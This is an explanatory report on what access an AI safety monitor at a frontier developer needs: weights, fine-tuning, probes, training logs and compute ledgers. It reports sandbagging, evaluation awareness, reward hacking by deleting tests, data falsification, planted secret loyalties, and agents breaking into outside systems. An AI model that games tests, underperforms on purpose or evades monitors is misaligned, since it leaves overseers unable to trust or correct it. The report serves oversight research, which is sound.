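# What Access an AI Safety Monitor Needs: Model Weights, Training Logs and Internal Tools

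## What a safety monitor is and which decisions it judges

An independent monitor is an outside person or team that a court order or a settlement with the government places inside an organization to check that it complies with the terms. American courts have sent monitors into prisons and school districts, and prosecutors have sent them into companies that broke securities law or paid bribes abroad. An AI safety monitor would do this work at a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. It would have to judge whether a training run should continue and whether a finished model is fit for release, and the value of its judgments would depend on what it could see.

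As far as public reporting shows, nobody has appointed an AI safety monitor yet. The evidence on what access one would need therefore comes from monitors in other industries and from outside researchers whom AI developers have admitted voluntarily, though neither group has done exactly this job.

### What a monitor can do

The older kind of monitor is an agent of the court. *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (Root, 2014) gives the example of the Texas prison system, where a federal court found cruel and unusual punishment in 1981 and appointed a special master, with several monitors to assist him. The special master could hold hearings, find facts and make recommendations to the judge. Such an agent owes the parties little beyond a truthful report on whether they are complying.

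Corporate monitors are newer. Prosecutors began to use them in earnest in the mid-1990s, according to *Compliance Monitoring and State Attorney General Investigations*, a history from the National Association of Attorneys General. The company usually agrees to pay an outsider to supervise its reform, and in return it avoids a prosecution that might destroy it.

*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) set out terms that federal prosecutors still build on. It covers agreements under which prosecutors hold back charges, or never file them, as long as the company keeps its promises. The monitor works for neither side. It checks whether the company complies with the terms meant to stop the misconduct from recurring, and it may report to both the company and the government. If the company rejects a recommendation, either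 the company or the monitor tells the government and gives the company's reasons. Prosecutors consider the refusal when they decide whether the company has kept the agreement.

A corporate monitor of this kind cannot stop anything by itself. At an AI developer, it would report its findings about a training run, but any order to halt would have to come from a court or from prosecutors who could still bring charges. It would report some findings directly to the government instead of the company. Morford lists circumstances in which a monitor should report new misconduct this way, and the first is a risk to public health or safety.

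Root doubts that the monitor is as neutral as Morford claims, because companies and the public see it as the government's agent and the agreements shape the role that way. She also distinguishes a monitor from a gatekeeper, who acts before any wrongdoing and has power because it can withhold consent the company needs, while a monitor comes in after a failure to identify its cause and recommend changes. This distinction is awkward for AI because the decisions at issue, to train and to release, lie in the future. A court or prosecutor who wanted a monitor's view on them would have to write that into the order or agreement.

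Companies also have a say in who monitors them, even when the monitor is imposed. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* (2023), which applies to the local federal prosecutors' offices, the company proposes three candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors can reject all three, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve the final choice. For cases handled by the department's Criminal Division, Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) calls for three to five candidates, caps the monitor's hourly rates and requires prosecutors to approve the cost of each phase of work before it begins. Neither policy applies when a judge appoints a monitor directly.

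Few companies are given a monitor. Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One* counts five monitorships from the department's Fraud Section in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. Galeotti tells prosecutors to do without a monitor where an existing regulator can exercise enough oversight, and to consider whether outside experts the company hired voluntarily make one unnecessary. A developer that already has evaluators in its offices could argue that it doesn't need a monitor for the same reason.

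### Other people who check a developer

An evaluator tests a model or a developer's safeguards under an agreement with the developer that sets the limits of the test. When OpenAI admitted four evaluators in November 2026, it in many cases kept the right to approve team members and to choose which staff the evaluators could talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

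A financial auditor compares a company's claims and practices with a standard and issues an opinion that outsiders can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the same for AI, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and redacted reports for everyone else. The company still hires the auditor, whose leverage is the ability to withhold a favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues find that current outside assessments fall well short of this, partly because developers can influence their timing, their scope and what the assessors publish.

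A regulator gets its authority from statute, covers a whole industry and can act before a company fails. An internal safety team is made up of employees, who usually see more than any outsider but answer to the management whose plans they check. An internal body can still have real power. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 allow OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model.

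| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who receives its findings | What follows if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A court, or prosecutors choosing from the company's candidates | The court or the government, and usually the company | The court or prosecutors can treat the refusal as a breach |
| Evaluator | The developer, by contract | The developer, and the public as far as the contract allows | The evaluator can disclose the gap if the contract permits, or walk away |
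| Auditor | The company under audit | The board and executives in full, outsiders in shorter form | The auditor can qualify or withhold its opinion |
| Regulator | The state, under a statute | The regulator itself | Whatever penalties the statute provides |
| Internal safety team | The company | Management, and sometimes the board | Staff can appeal to the board or resign |

A job title doesn't reliably show which row applies. In civil settlements, the U.S. Department of Justice counts any third party who checks compliance as a monitor, even one titled trustee or auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an "external auditor" of model safety by 31 December 2026. That auditor will not be a monitor. The companies made the promise under a White House accord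 that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation.

In early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have an imposed safety monitor. (Overseers for antitrust or privacy matters do a different job.) California's November suit against OpenAI could lead to the first appointment. The state wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

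### How a developer makes and uses a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. Training determines the values of these numbers.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a program splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of that token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much that nobody set out to teach it.

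Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scorer assigns a reward to each attempt. The full record of one attempt is called a rollout. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes more attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the scorer checks only that the program passes its tests, a model that deletes the failing test gets the same reward as one that repairs the fault, and training reinforces both behaviors.

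Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at one moment) so that engineers can resume after a crash or return to an earlier state. A monitor has to distinguish between checkpoints because each is a different version of the model, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

A developer can use a checkpoint internally long before any customer sees it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. They expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, because their own AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable they can automate. They think that some systems may only ever be used internally. They also acknowledge that much about how companies use models internally is not publicly known.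 The last step is release, when the developer lets outsiders use the model through its servers or publishes the weights.

### Three decisions and the claims behind them

An invented case will serve as the running example. A developer under a monitor is training a dense model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, with 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. By a common approximation, pre-training costs six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections. The run therefore needs about

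6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (also an invented figure), the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and pre-training takes 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks. Reinforcement learning adds to that time.

The monitor would judge three decisions: whether to start or continue the training run, whether to use the model internally, and whether to release it. Each depends on factual claims, some of which evaluators have begun to test. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's evaluators, set out to check: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that the model has not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. All four concern subversion,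 but a monitor would also have to check simpler claims, such as that the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

The training decision comes up repeatedly. Ten weeks is long enough for a model to gain abilities that it lacked at the last check, so the monitor needs a view at the start, at agreed checkpoints and whenever something goes wrong. To start or continue the run, the developer must be right that:

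- the run is the one it described, with this model, this data and this many accelerators, and no undeclared large run is going on beside it;
- the rewards do not favour deception, sabotage or cheating;
- the latest checkpoint has not crossed any threshold of dangerous ability at which the developer promised to stop or to add protection;
- the model cannot reach outside systems from its training and test machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face;
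- staff have recorded the faults and interventions so far, and the repairs worked.

Internal use can begin while training is still under way, perhaps with one team and a half-finished checkpoint. Here the claims are about the company's own offices and systems:

- the developer knows which people and which automated agents use the model, and what each can do with it;
- the checkpoint in use is one that somebody tested, or differs from it in ways that do not matter;
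- the oversight system covers all of this use, and would catch an attempt by the model to get round it;
- the model has made no such attempt so far, or the developer has found and dealt with every one.

For release, the developer must be right about people whom it does not employ and cannot watch closely:

- the released model and its safeguards match the version under test;
- the testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, and the reported results include the bad ones;
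- the safeguards hold against users who work at defeating them;
- no known serious incident remains without an explanation or a remedy.

A monitor cannot settle lists like these by testing the model alone. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one component, because risk arises from how digital systems, hardware and governance interact, and harm can occur even if a model is never released to the public. They add that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes.

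The claims also don't establish whether a run *should* continue, because that depends on how much risk is tolerable, which cannot be determined by any amount of access. The court order or settlement has to set that standard. The monitor checks whether the facts the developer offers under it are true, and the question for each claim is what is the least access that would let an outsider find it false.

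The question is whether the monitor could refute a claim, because a developer can nearly always produce evidence that agrees with it. Suppose the invented developer claims that its scorers never rewarded a model for deleting a test. The monitor could give the finished model a hundred repair jobs and watch it do every one honestly. But a model that cheats once in a thousand jobs would probably pass too, so a pass is weak evidence. The monitor could find a counterexample by searching the rollouts for deleted tests and checking what rewards those rollouts earned.

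Morford holds that a monitor's responsibilities should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the misconduct recurring, but he also warns against making them so narrow that the monitor cannot evaluate the reforms. Under Galeotti's rules, a monitor that wants to exceed its approved budget must show prosecutors that the extra work is necessary. Each added access permission also gives one more person the chance to leak the model weights or a trade secret.

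The access a monitor needs depends on whether the developer might be mistaken or might be lying. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor takes on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company supplies. Only the highest can rule out significant deception, and they think the top two levels are not yet achievable. A company gets a monitor because it has already failed, so the monitor has less reason than an ordinary auditor to trust the company. But Brundage and colleagues' assessment implies that nobody yet has a complete method for auditing without relying on the company's word.

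## Access to the model and its weights

An order that gives a monitor "access to the weights" could mean at least four things. The monitor might query the released model, as any customer can. It might query a version without safeguards and also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. It might run experiments on the model's internals, using the developer's machines. Or it might have custody, meaning it holds its own copy of the weights. The developer will want to read the phrase narrowly and the monitor broadly, so the order should specify which of these it grants.

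### From queries to custody

In the simplest form of black-box access, the monitor sends inputs to the released model and reads its outputs. This tests the product that people use, with the developer's filters and hidden instructions in place, so a monitor should keep doing it even when it has deeper access. But if a request for help with a cyberattack is refused, the monitor can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or never received the request because a separate filter stopped it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the defects of black-box testing.

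The developer can remove some of the doubt by switching off the filters, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which it has trained to answer any request, however harmful. If the model still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability. Access to the chain of thought also helps, because a model sometimes writes there that it will answer badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers received early checkpoints, that some testers compared models with and without safety measures, and that several organisations could read the chain of thought. By default, though, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends for the public. A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so a monitor can use it to measure what the model could do but not to determine how the released model will behave.

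White-box access means reading or changing a model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its gradients (how much a small change in a weight or activation would change the output). A monitor can do all this without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when auditors can run whatever processes they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

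Custody removes that last restriction. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model of 1 trillion parameters would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The monitor would need its own machines to run it. If each accelerator had 100 gigabytes of memory, holding the weights alone would take 20 of them. That is a lot of equipment for a monitor, but a government or criminal group that stole the drive could obtain it.

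Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Each higher level also comes with more information about the model. They wanted to help define the word "appropriate" in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI law.

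| What the monitor may do | Term in Casper and colleagues | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Query the released model only | Black-box | Below the lowest level |
| Query before release, with safeguards off and the chain of thought visible | Black-box | AL1 |
| Also fine-tune on its own data and see the probabilities of possible next tokens | Partly grey-box, partly de facto white-box | AL2 |
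| Also read and change activations, use gradients and choose how fine-tuning works | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Keep a copy of the weights | White-box | Not part of any level |

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on the tester's own data under grey-box access (AL2) and note that developers have offered it before. The difference matters because fine-tuning may be the most useful thing a monitor can ask for.

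### How a monitor would fine-tune a model or read its activations

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. A monitor would use it to look for abilities that the model has but doesn't show. The monitor first scores the model on a test, such as finding security flaws in software, then trains it on a few correct solutions to similar problems and repeats the test. A handful of examples can't teach much about a hard subject, so a large jump in the score suggests the ability was already there.

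*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the activations, it classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. When it could train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the team still did poorly because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

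This matters less for a monitor than it did for the players, because the monitor is checking the developer's claim that the latest checkpoint has not crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If one worked example raises the score above the threshold, that casts doubt on the claim whether or not the model was hiding anything, at least if the threshold covers abilities that a thief or a user could bring out with modest effort. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that a password lock may be easier to break than concealment that arises from a model's own goals.

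Reading activations works differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models for a sign that the model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer of the model, they recorded the activations for each prompt's last token, subtracted one set from the other and averaged over the pairs:

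direction = (1/16) × Σ (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

Any new prompt then gets a score for how far its activations point along this direction. A low score means the model is processing the prompt more the way it processes tests. This kind of tool is called a linear probe.

Heidari and colleagues tested the probe by using it to score ordinary conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. They measured how often a random conversation scored higher than a random benchmark question, which would be half the time if the probe were useless. At the best layer, the figure exceeded 70% for every model. That is better than chance but modest, and some of the difference may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like chat.

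The monitor can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. The monitor then checks whether the behavior changes. This shows whether the internal signal affects what the model does, which a probe can't show.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of the argument that black-box access is not enough. It rests on three premises:

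1. A tester who can only query a model sees a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and so can show that a failure exists but not that none does.
2. Access to the internals lets the tester find failures that queries miss.
3. The developer can give this access without letting the weights leave its servers.

They conclude that auditors should get deeper access when an audit requires closer scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues make much the same argument for tests of dangerous abilities, and expect testers with deeper access to overlook fewer of them. They suggest AL3 for, among other cases, models whose release depends on the result of the evaluation. That would include models evaluated by a monitor with a say in release decisions.

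The argument is about hidden failures. Nobody needs gradients to discover that a model gives bad medical advice every third time.

### What a clean run of trials proves

The limits of querying are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, and that a monitor runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

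(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At 10 million uses a day, that bound would still allow 10,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials. If each trial were a ten-minute task for an AI agent, the testing would take 5 million hours.

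OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September 2026. Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester would have had an 84% chance of missing the behavior in 100 runs and an 18% chance of missing it in 1,000. Apollo needed only query access to get its result, but it had to run a great many queries.

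The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon are not 3,000 independent samples of what millions of users will type. A failure with a narrow trigger can go undetected however large n is. Lamerton and Roger (2026) showed this with small models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to encourage violence on behalf of one politician, but only in conversations with users whose extreme views would help that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Five querying techniques detected nothing on any of the models unless the auditor already knew the politician's name, and even then the best technique worked 17% of the time.

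Lamerton and Roger's result supports the claim that queries miss things, but they did not try white-box tools, so it doesn't show whether those tools would have helped. White-box access also doesn't improve the sampling bound. A search through the internals can find an input that makes the model fail, but it doesn't show how often users will enter such an input, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists.

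### Whether looking inside finds more

Access to a model's weights should help a tester find harmful behavior. The tester can use gradients to calculate which change to an input would most raise the chance of a harmful answer, make the change and repeat. This is harder with text than with images because words cannot change by small amounts, but Casper and colleagues describe several workarounds. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. The tester can also alter the model's activations directly, without finding a prompt that produces them.

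A tester without internal access can get some of this advantage by running a gradient search on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting attack on the closed one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

The more serious objection is that interpretability, the study of what a model's internals mean, is still immature. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model using ordinary chat and at most one additional tool. With chat alone, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, a black-box technique in which a second model wrote varied openings and the target continued them as plain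 text. The white-box tools, which use the model's internals, did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped somewhat on the easier targets, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one that steered the model toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

This weakens the second premise, though perhaps less than it would appear from the numbers. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A skilled human might do better with the same tools. The technique that beat the white-box tools also bypasses the chat format, which most products do not let users do, so a monitor that could only query the released product might have been unable to use it.

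Some white-box results are better. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in model predictions in some cases where a black-box test found little. The paper also points out that Casper and colleagues suggested promising directions but gave no concrete procedure for an audit. In the sandbagging game, a probe for deception correctly identified one of the sandbaggers, but it also raised false alarms over harmless quirks that the opposing team had planted, such as double negatives.

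A fine-tuning interface may be enough for many purposes. Evidence from Taylor and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities better than probes do, and it doesn't require a theory of what the activations mean. It is less useful for finding out how a model would behave. Training a model on correct answers can reveal that it is able to write an exploit, but not whether it would use one against its own developer. A monitor that doesn't suspect a secret loyalty can't train the model on demonstrations of it, and such training might itself create the loyalty.

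### Time and equipment

Casper and colleagues suggest two ways to give auditors white-box access without exposing the weights to leaks: an interface that runs the auditor's commands, or a secure room on the developer's premises. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and Brundage and colleagues described such access that month as "currently highly limited". Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, has since done such work at OpenAI.

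Deeper tests also take longer. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues would allow more than that at AL3. Actual evaluations have been much shorter. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra. The investigating team lost the sandbagging game even though it spent up to 240 working hours on five models and had prepared most of its methods in advance.

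A developer can wait four weeks before a release decision, but the training decision is harder. Four weeks is 40% of the hypothetical ten-week run, so the model would be quite different by the time the monitor finished a thorough study of one checkpoint. The monitor would have to prepare quick tests in advance, run them automatically on each new checkpoint, and do the slower work only when those tests flagged a possible problem.

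Some evidence suggests that this could work. Heidari and colleagues followed two open models through their stages of training. The direction that separated tests from ordinary use hardly changed after the first stage of fine-tuning. Its similarity between later stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. But its similarity to the direction after pre-training was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. A probe built late in training might therefore last for the rest of the run, while one built during pre-training would probably need rebuilding. Both models were far smaller than a frontier model.

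A monitor may also lack the equipment to run its own tests on the weights. To find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI itself fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, then asked outsiders to review the method and results. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure or expertise to do the fine-tuning. That may well be true, but a monitor in this position would be checking the developer's account of an experiment instead of running one. A court could order the developer to supply the computing time.

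### When the model recognises the test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But models can recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness," and this has become common enough to undermine the assumption. It is also the best current argument for white-box access.

Apollo's work on Astra shows the limits of querying a model, even with safeguards reduced and reasoning visible. Apollo could read the chain of thought for two of its three days. At the second-highest reasoning setting (OpenAI's "xhigh"), Astra wrote that it was or might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.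 Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic document that describes an outside evaluator declining to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Its chain of thought often included the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, the exercise made it look more dangerous than it is.

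One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of cases. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test.

But leaving out those cases removes only the awareness that the models put into words, which may be a small part of it. Heidari and colleagues compared what their probes detected with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt, and found almost no relationship. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any model at any layer, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Flaws in the probe may partly explain the weak correlation, but a correlation this weak is still a poor basis for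 assuming that a model is unaware when its answer shows no sign of awareness.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading it. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to reason in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for a monitor, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. Transformer, a publication about AI, observed that because Astra writes down less than earlier models, its true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured rate.

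With white-box access, a tester can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6 through steering. According to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while results on other tests changed little. The obvious explanation is that the model behaves slightly worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. Anthropic also suggested that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the steering made it worse at doing so. Steering also seems to have reduced what the model wrote about tests more than what it represented internally.

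hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. White-box measurement put awareness at about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing it again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception or power-seeking. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any steering.

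These experiments are not conclusive, but they are the only ones described here that test whether a model's good behavior depends on recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic ran them on its own models. A monitor would want to choose the prompts and the steering strength itself, because a developer that chose both could probably find a combination that barely changed the model's behavior.

### Which claims need white-box access or custody

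A monitor can check most of the developer's claims without access to the model's internals. It can test whether the safeguards hold against determined users by attacking the released product; gradient methods are useful but not essential. To test whether a checkpoint has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, the monitor needs a version without safeguards and a fine-tuning interface (AL2). If the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, the monitor also needs fine-tuning to test the safeguards, because users will have it. To check whether the rewards favoured cheating, the monitor needs the training records, as it does for the deleted tests.

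The monitor needs white-box access when the developer claims that good behavior in tests is evidence of good behavior in use, and the model can recognise the tests. Records of real internal use provide some of the missing evidence, but they cover only the situations that have come up so far. With white-box access, the monitor can suppress the model's recognition of tests. If the model then behaves much worse, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim. No change in behavior supports the claim only mildly, because the probe may have missed the relevant signal. The monitor also needs white-box access when the developer's own oversight depends on activations, because nobody can check such a system from the outside. OpenAI has mentioned activation monitoring as a possible replacement for reading the chain of thought.

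None of the claims requires the monitor to have custody of the weights. In Casper and colleagues' list of audit techniques, copying the parameters is the only item that auditors cannot do through restricted access, and copying is not itself a test. Custody would protect against a dishonest developer, who could otherwise watch the monitor's experiments and train the model to pass them, or return false activations. But secure enclaves, which run agreed code on data that the machine's operator cannot read, aim to provide the same protection with less risk.

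A copy would not even show that the monitor had the model that customers use, because the developer would have supplied the file. To check this, the monitor needs a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. It would record the fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the machines that serve customers. Developers often compress the weights before serving a model, which changes the fingerprint, so the monitor would have to check the compression too. The remaining use for a copy is as evidence, in case the developer deletes a checkpoint that a court later wants to examine. An order to preserve the checkpoint, with its fingerprint on file, would keep that evidence available without the monitor holding a copy it could lose.

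## Training logs and compute records

A monitor that studies only the weights sees only the result of training, but two of the developer's claims are about how the training went: that the rewards did not favour cheating, and that no undeclared large run is going on beside the declared one. To check both claims, the monitor needs a training log, which covers a single run in detail, and a compute ledger, which lists the accelerator-hours (one accelerator working for one hour) used by each job on all of the developer's hardware. Even a perfect log of the declared run gives no information about an undeclared run, and a ledger can't show what a run rewarded.

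### What a training log contains

Developers keep much of a training log because engineers need it to restart a run after a crash or to work out why a model got worse. An order should name the parts of the log it requires, because they may be stored in several systems and a developer could answer a request for "the log" with little more than a chart of the training curve.

| Part of the log | What it contains | What a monitor can check with it |
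|---|---|---|
| Settings | Model size, learning rate, random seeds, hardware and software versions | Whether this is the run that the developer described |
| Data list | The documents used, their sources and their order | Whether the model trained on dangerous material, and how much |
| Reward code | The programs that score the model's attempts | Which behaviors could earn a reward |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Tasks, tools, simulated machines and network rules | What the model could do during training, including whether it could reach outside systems |
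| Rollouts | Each attempt, with the reward it earned | What the model did, and what training reinforced |
| Measurements | Prediction errors, average rewards and test scores over time | When an ability or a fault appeared |
| Interventions | Restarts, repairs and changes to data or rewards, with reasons | Whether staff noticed faults and dealt with them |
| Checkpoint history | Each saved copy, its fingerprint and the copy it came from | Which version the testers had, and which version is in use |

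These records are most useful together. Suppose that a model's success rate on code-repair tasks jumps from 40% to 70% on the eighth day of reinforcement learning. The measurements show when the jump happened. The rollouts from that day show the model deleting failing tests, and the reward code shows that this raised the model's score because the scorer counted only the tests that remained. The intervention record shows that an engineer fixed the scorer on day eleven.

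The monitor then has to check the checkpoint history to see where the team resumed training. If the team went back to a checkpoint from day seven, the model lost whatever it had learned from the faulty rewards. If training carried on from the day-eleven checkpoint, the weights still reflect three days of reward for cheating, unless training with the repaired scorer has undone the effect.

The data list helps the monitor decide what to test. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that an auditor can aim its examination better if it knows, for example, that the data included texts on writing cyber exploits. Nobody can read 20 trillion tokens, so the monitor would search the list and read samples. Other models will have written some of the text. The list should identify the model and checkpoint that produced it, since a model can pick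 up faults from another model's output.

A full log also contains most of the instructions for reproducing the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts logs and codebases in the most technical of four categories of information that auditors might see. It finds that access to this category improves assurance but raises the security risk. A monitor could reduce the risk by searching the log on the developer's machines and copying only the entries that support a finding.

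### Looking for undeclared runs in the compute ledger

The ledger rests on simple arithmetic. The invented pre-training run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

(1.2 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10¹¹ accelerator-seconds, or about 83 million accelerator-hours.

On 50,000 accelerators that takes about 69 days. Over a 90-day quarter, the same accelerators offer

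50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million accelerator-hours.

About 25 million hours therefore need another explanation. Many legitimate explanations are possible, such as reinforcement learning, small experiments, staff using earlier models, work repeated after crashes and machines waiting for repair. But at the same rate, 25 million hours would provide 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a second model of about 540 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens.

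To show that no such run took place, the developer has to account for all its other workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the developer would give evidence about every workload, show that none contributed to a forbidden run, and show that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this "compute accounting" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They were writing about treaties between states that distrust each other, but a monitor at a company would make the same calculation.

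The result depends heavily on the figure for useful operations per second, which the developer supplies. If the accelerators actually perform 5 × 10¹⁴, the declared run needs only 67 million hours. A developer that still reports 83 million could then secretly use about 17 million hours, enough for 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An error in the figure can also hurt an honest developer. If the accelerators actually perform 3.2 × 10¹⁴, the declared run takes 104 million hours, and a monitor that assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ would suspect the developer of hiding 21 million of them.

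Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high efficiency, so that no operator gains hidden capacity by beating the estimate. They also suggest that the verifier offer technical help to an honest operator that falls short. A monitor inside a company can use a simpler method, asking the developer to run the declared training code for an hour and then comparing the measured speed with the times on the logged checkpoints. This would also show whether the developer had deliberately slowed the declared job to use some of the accelerators for something else.

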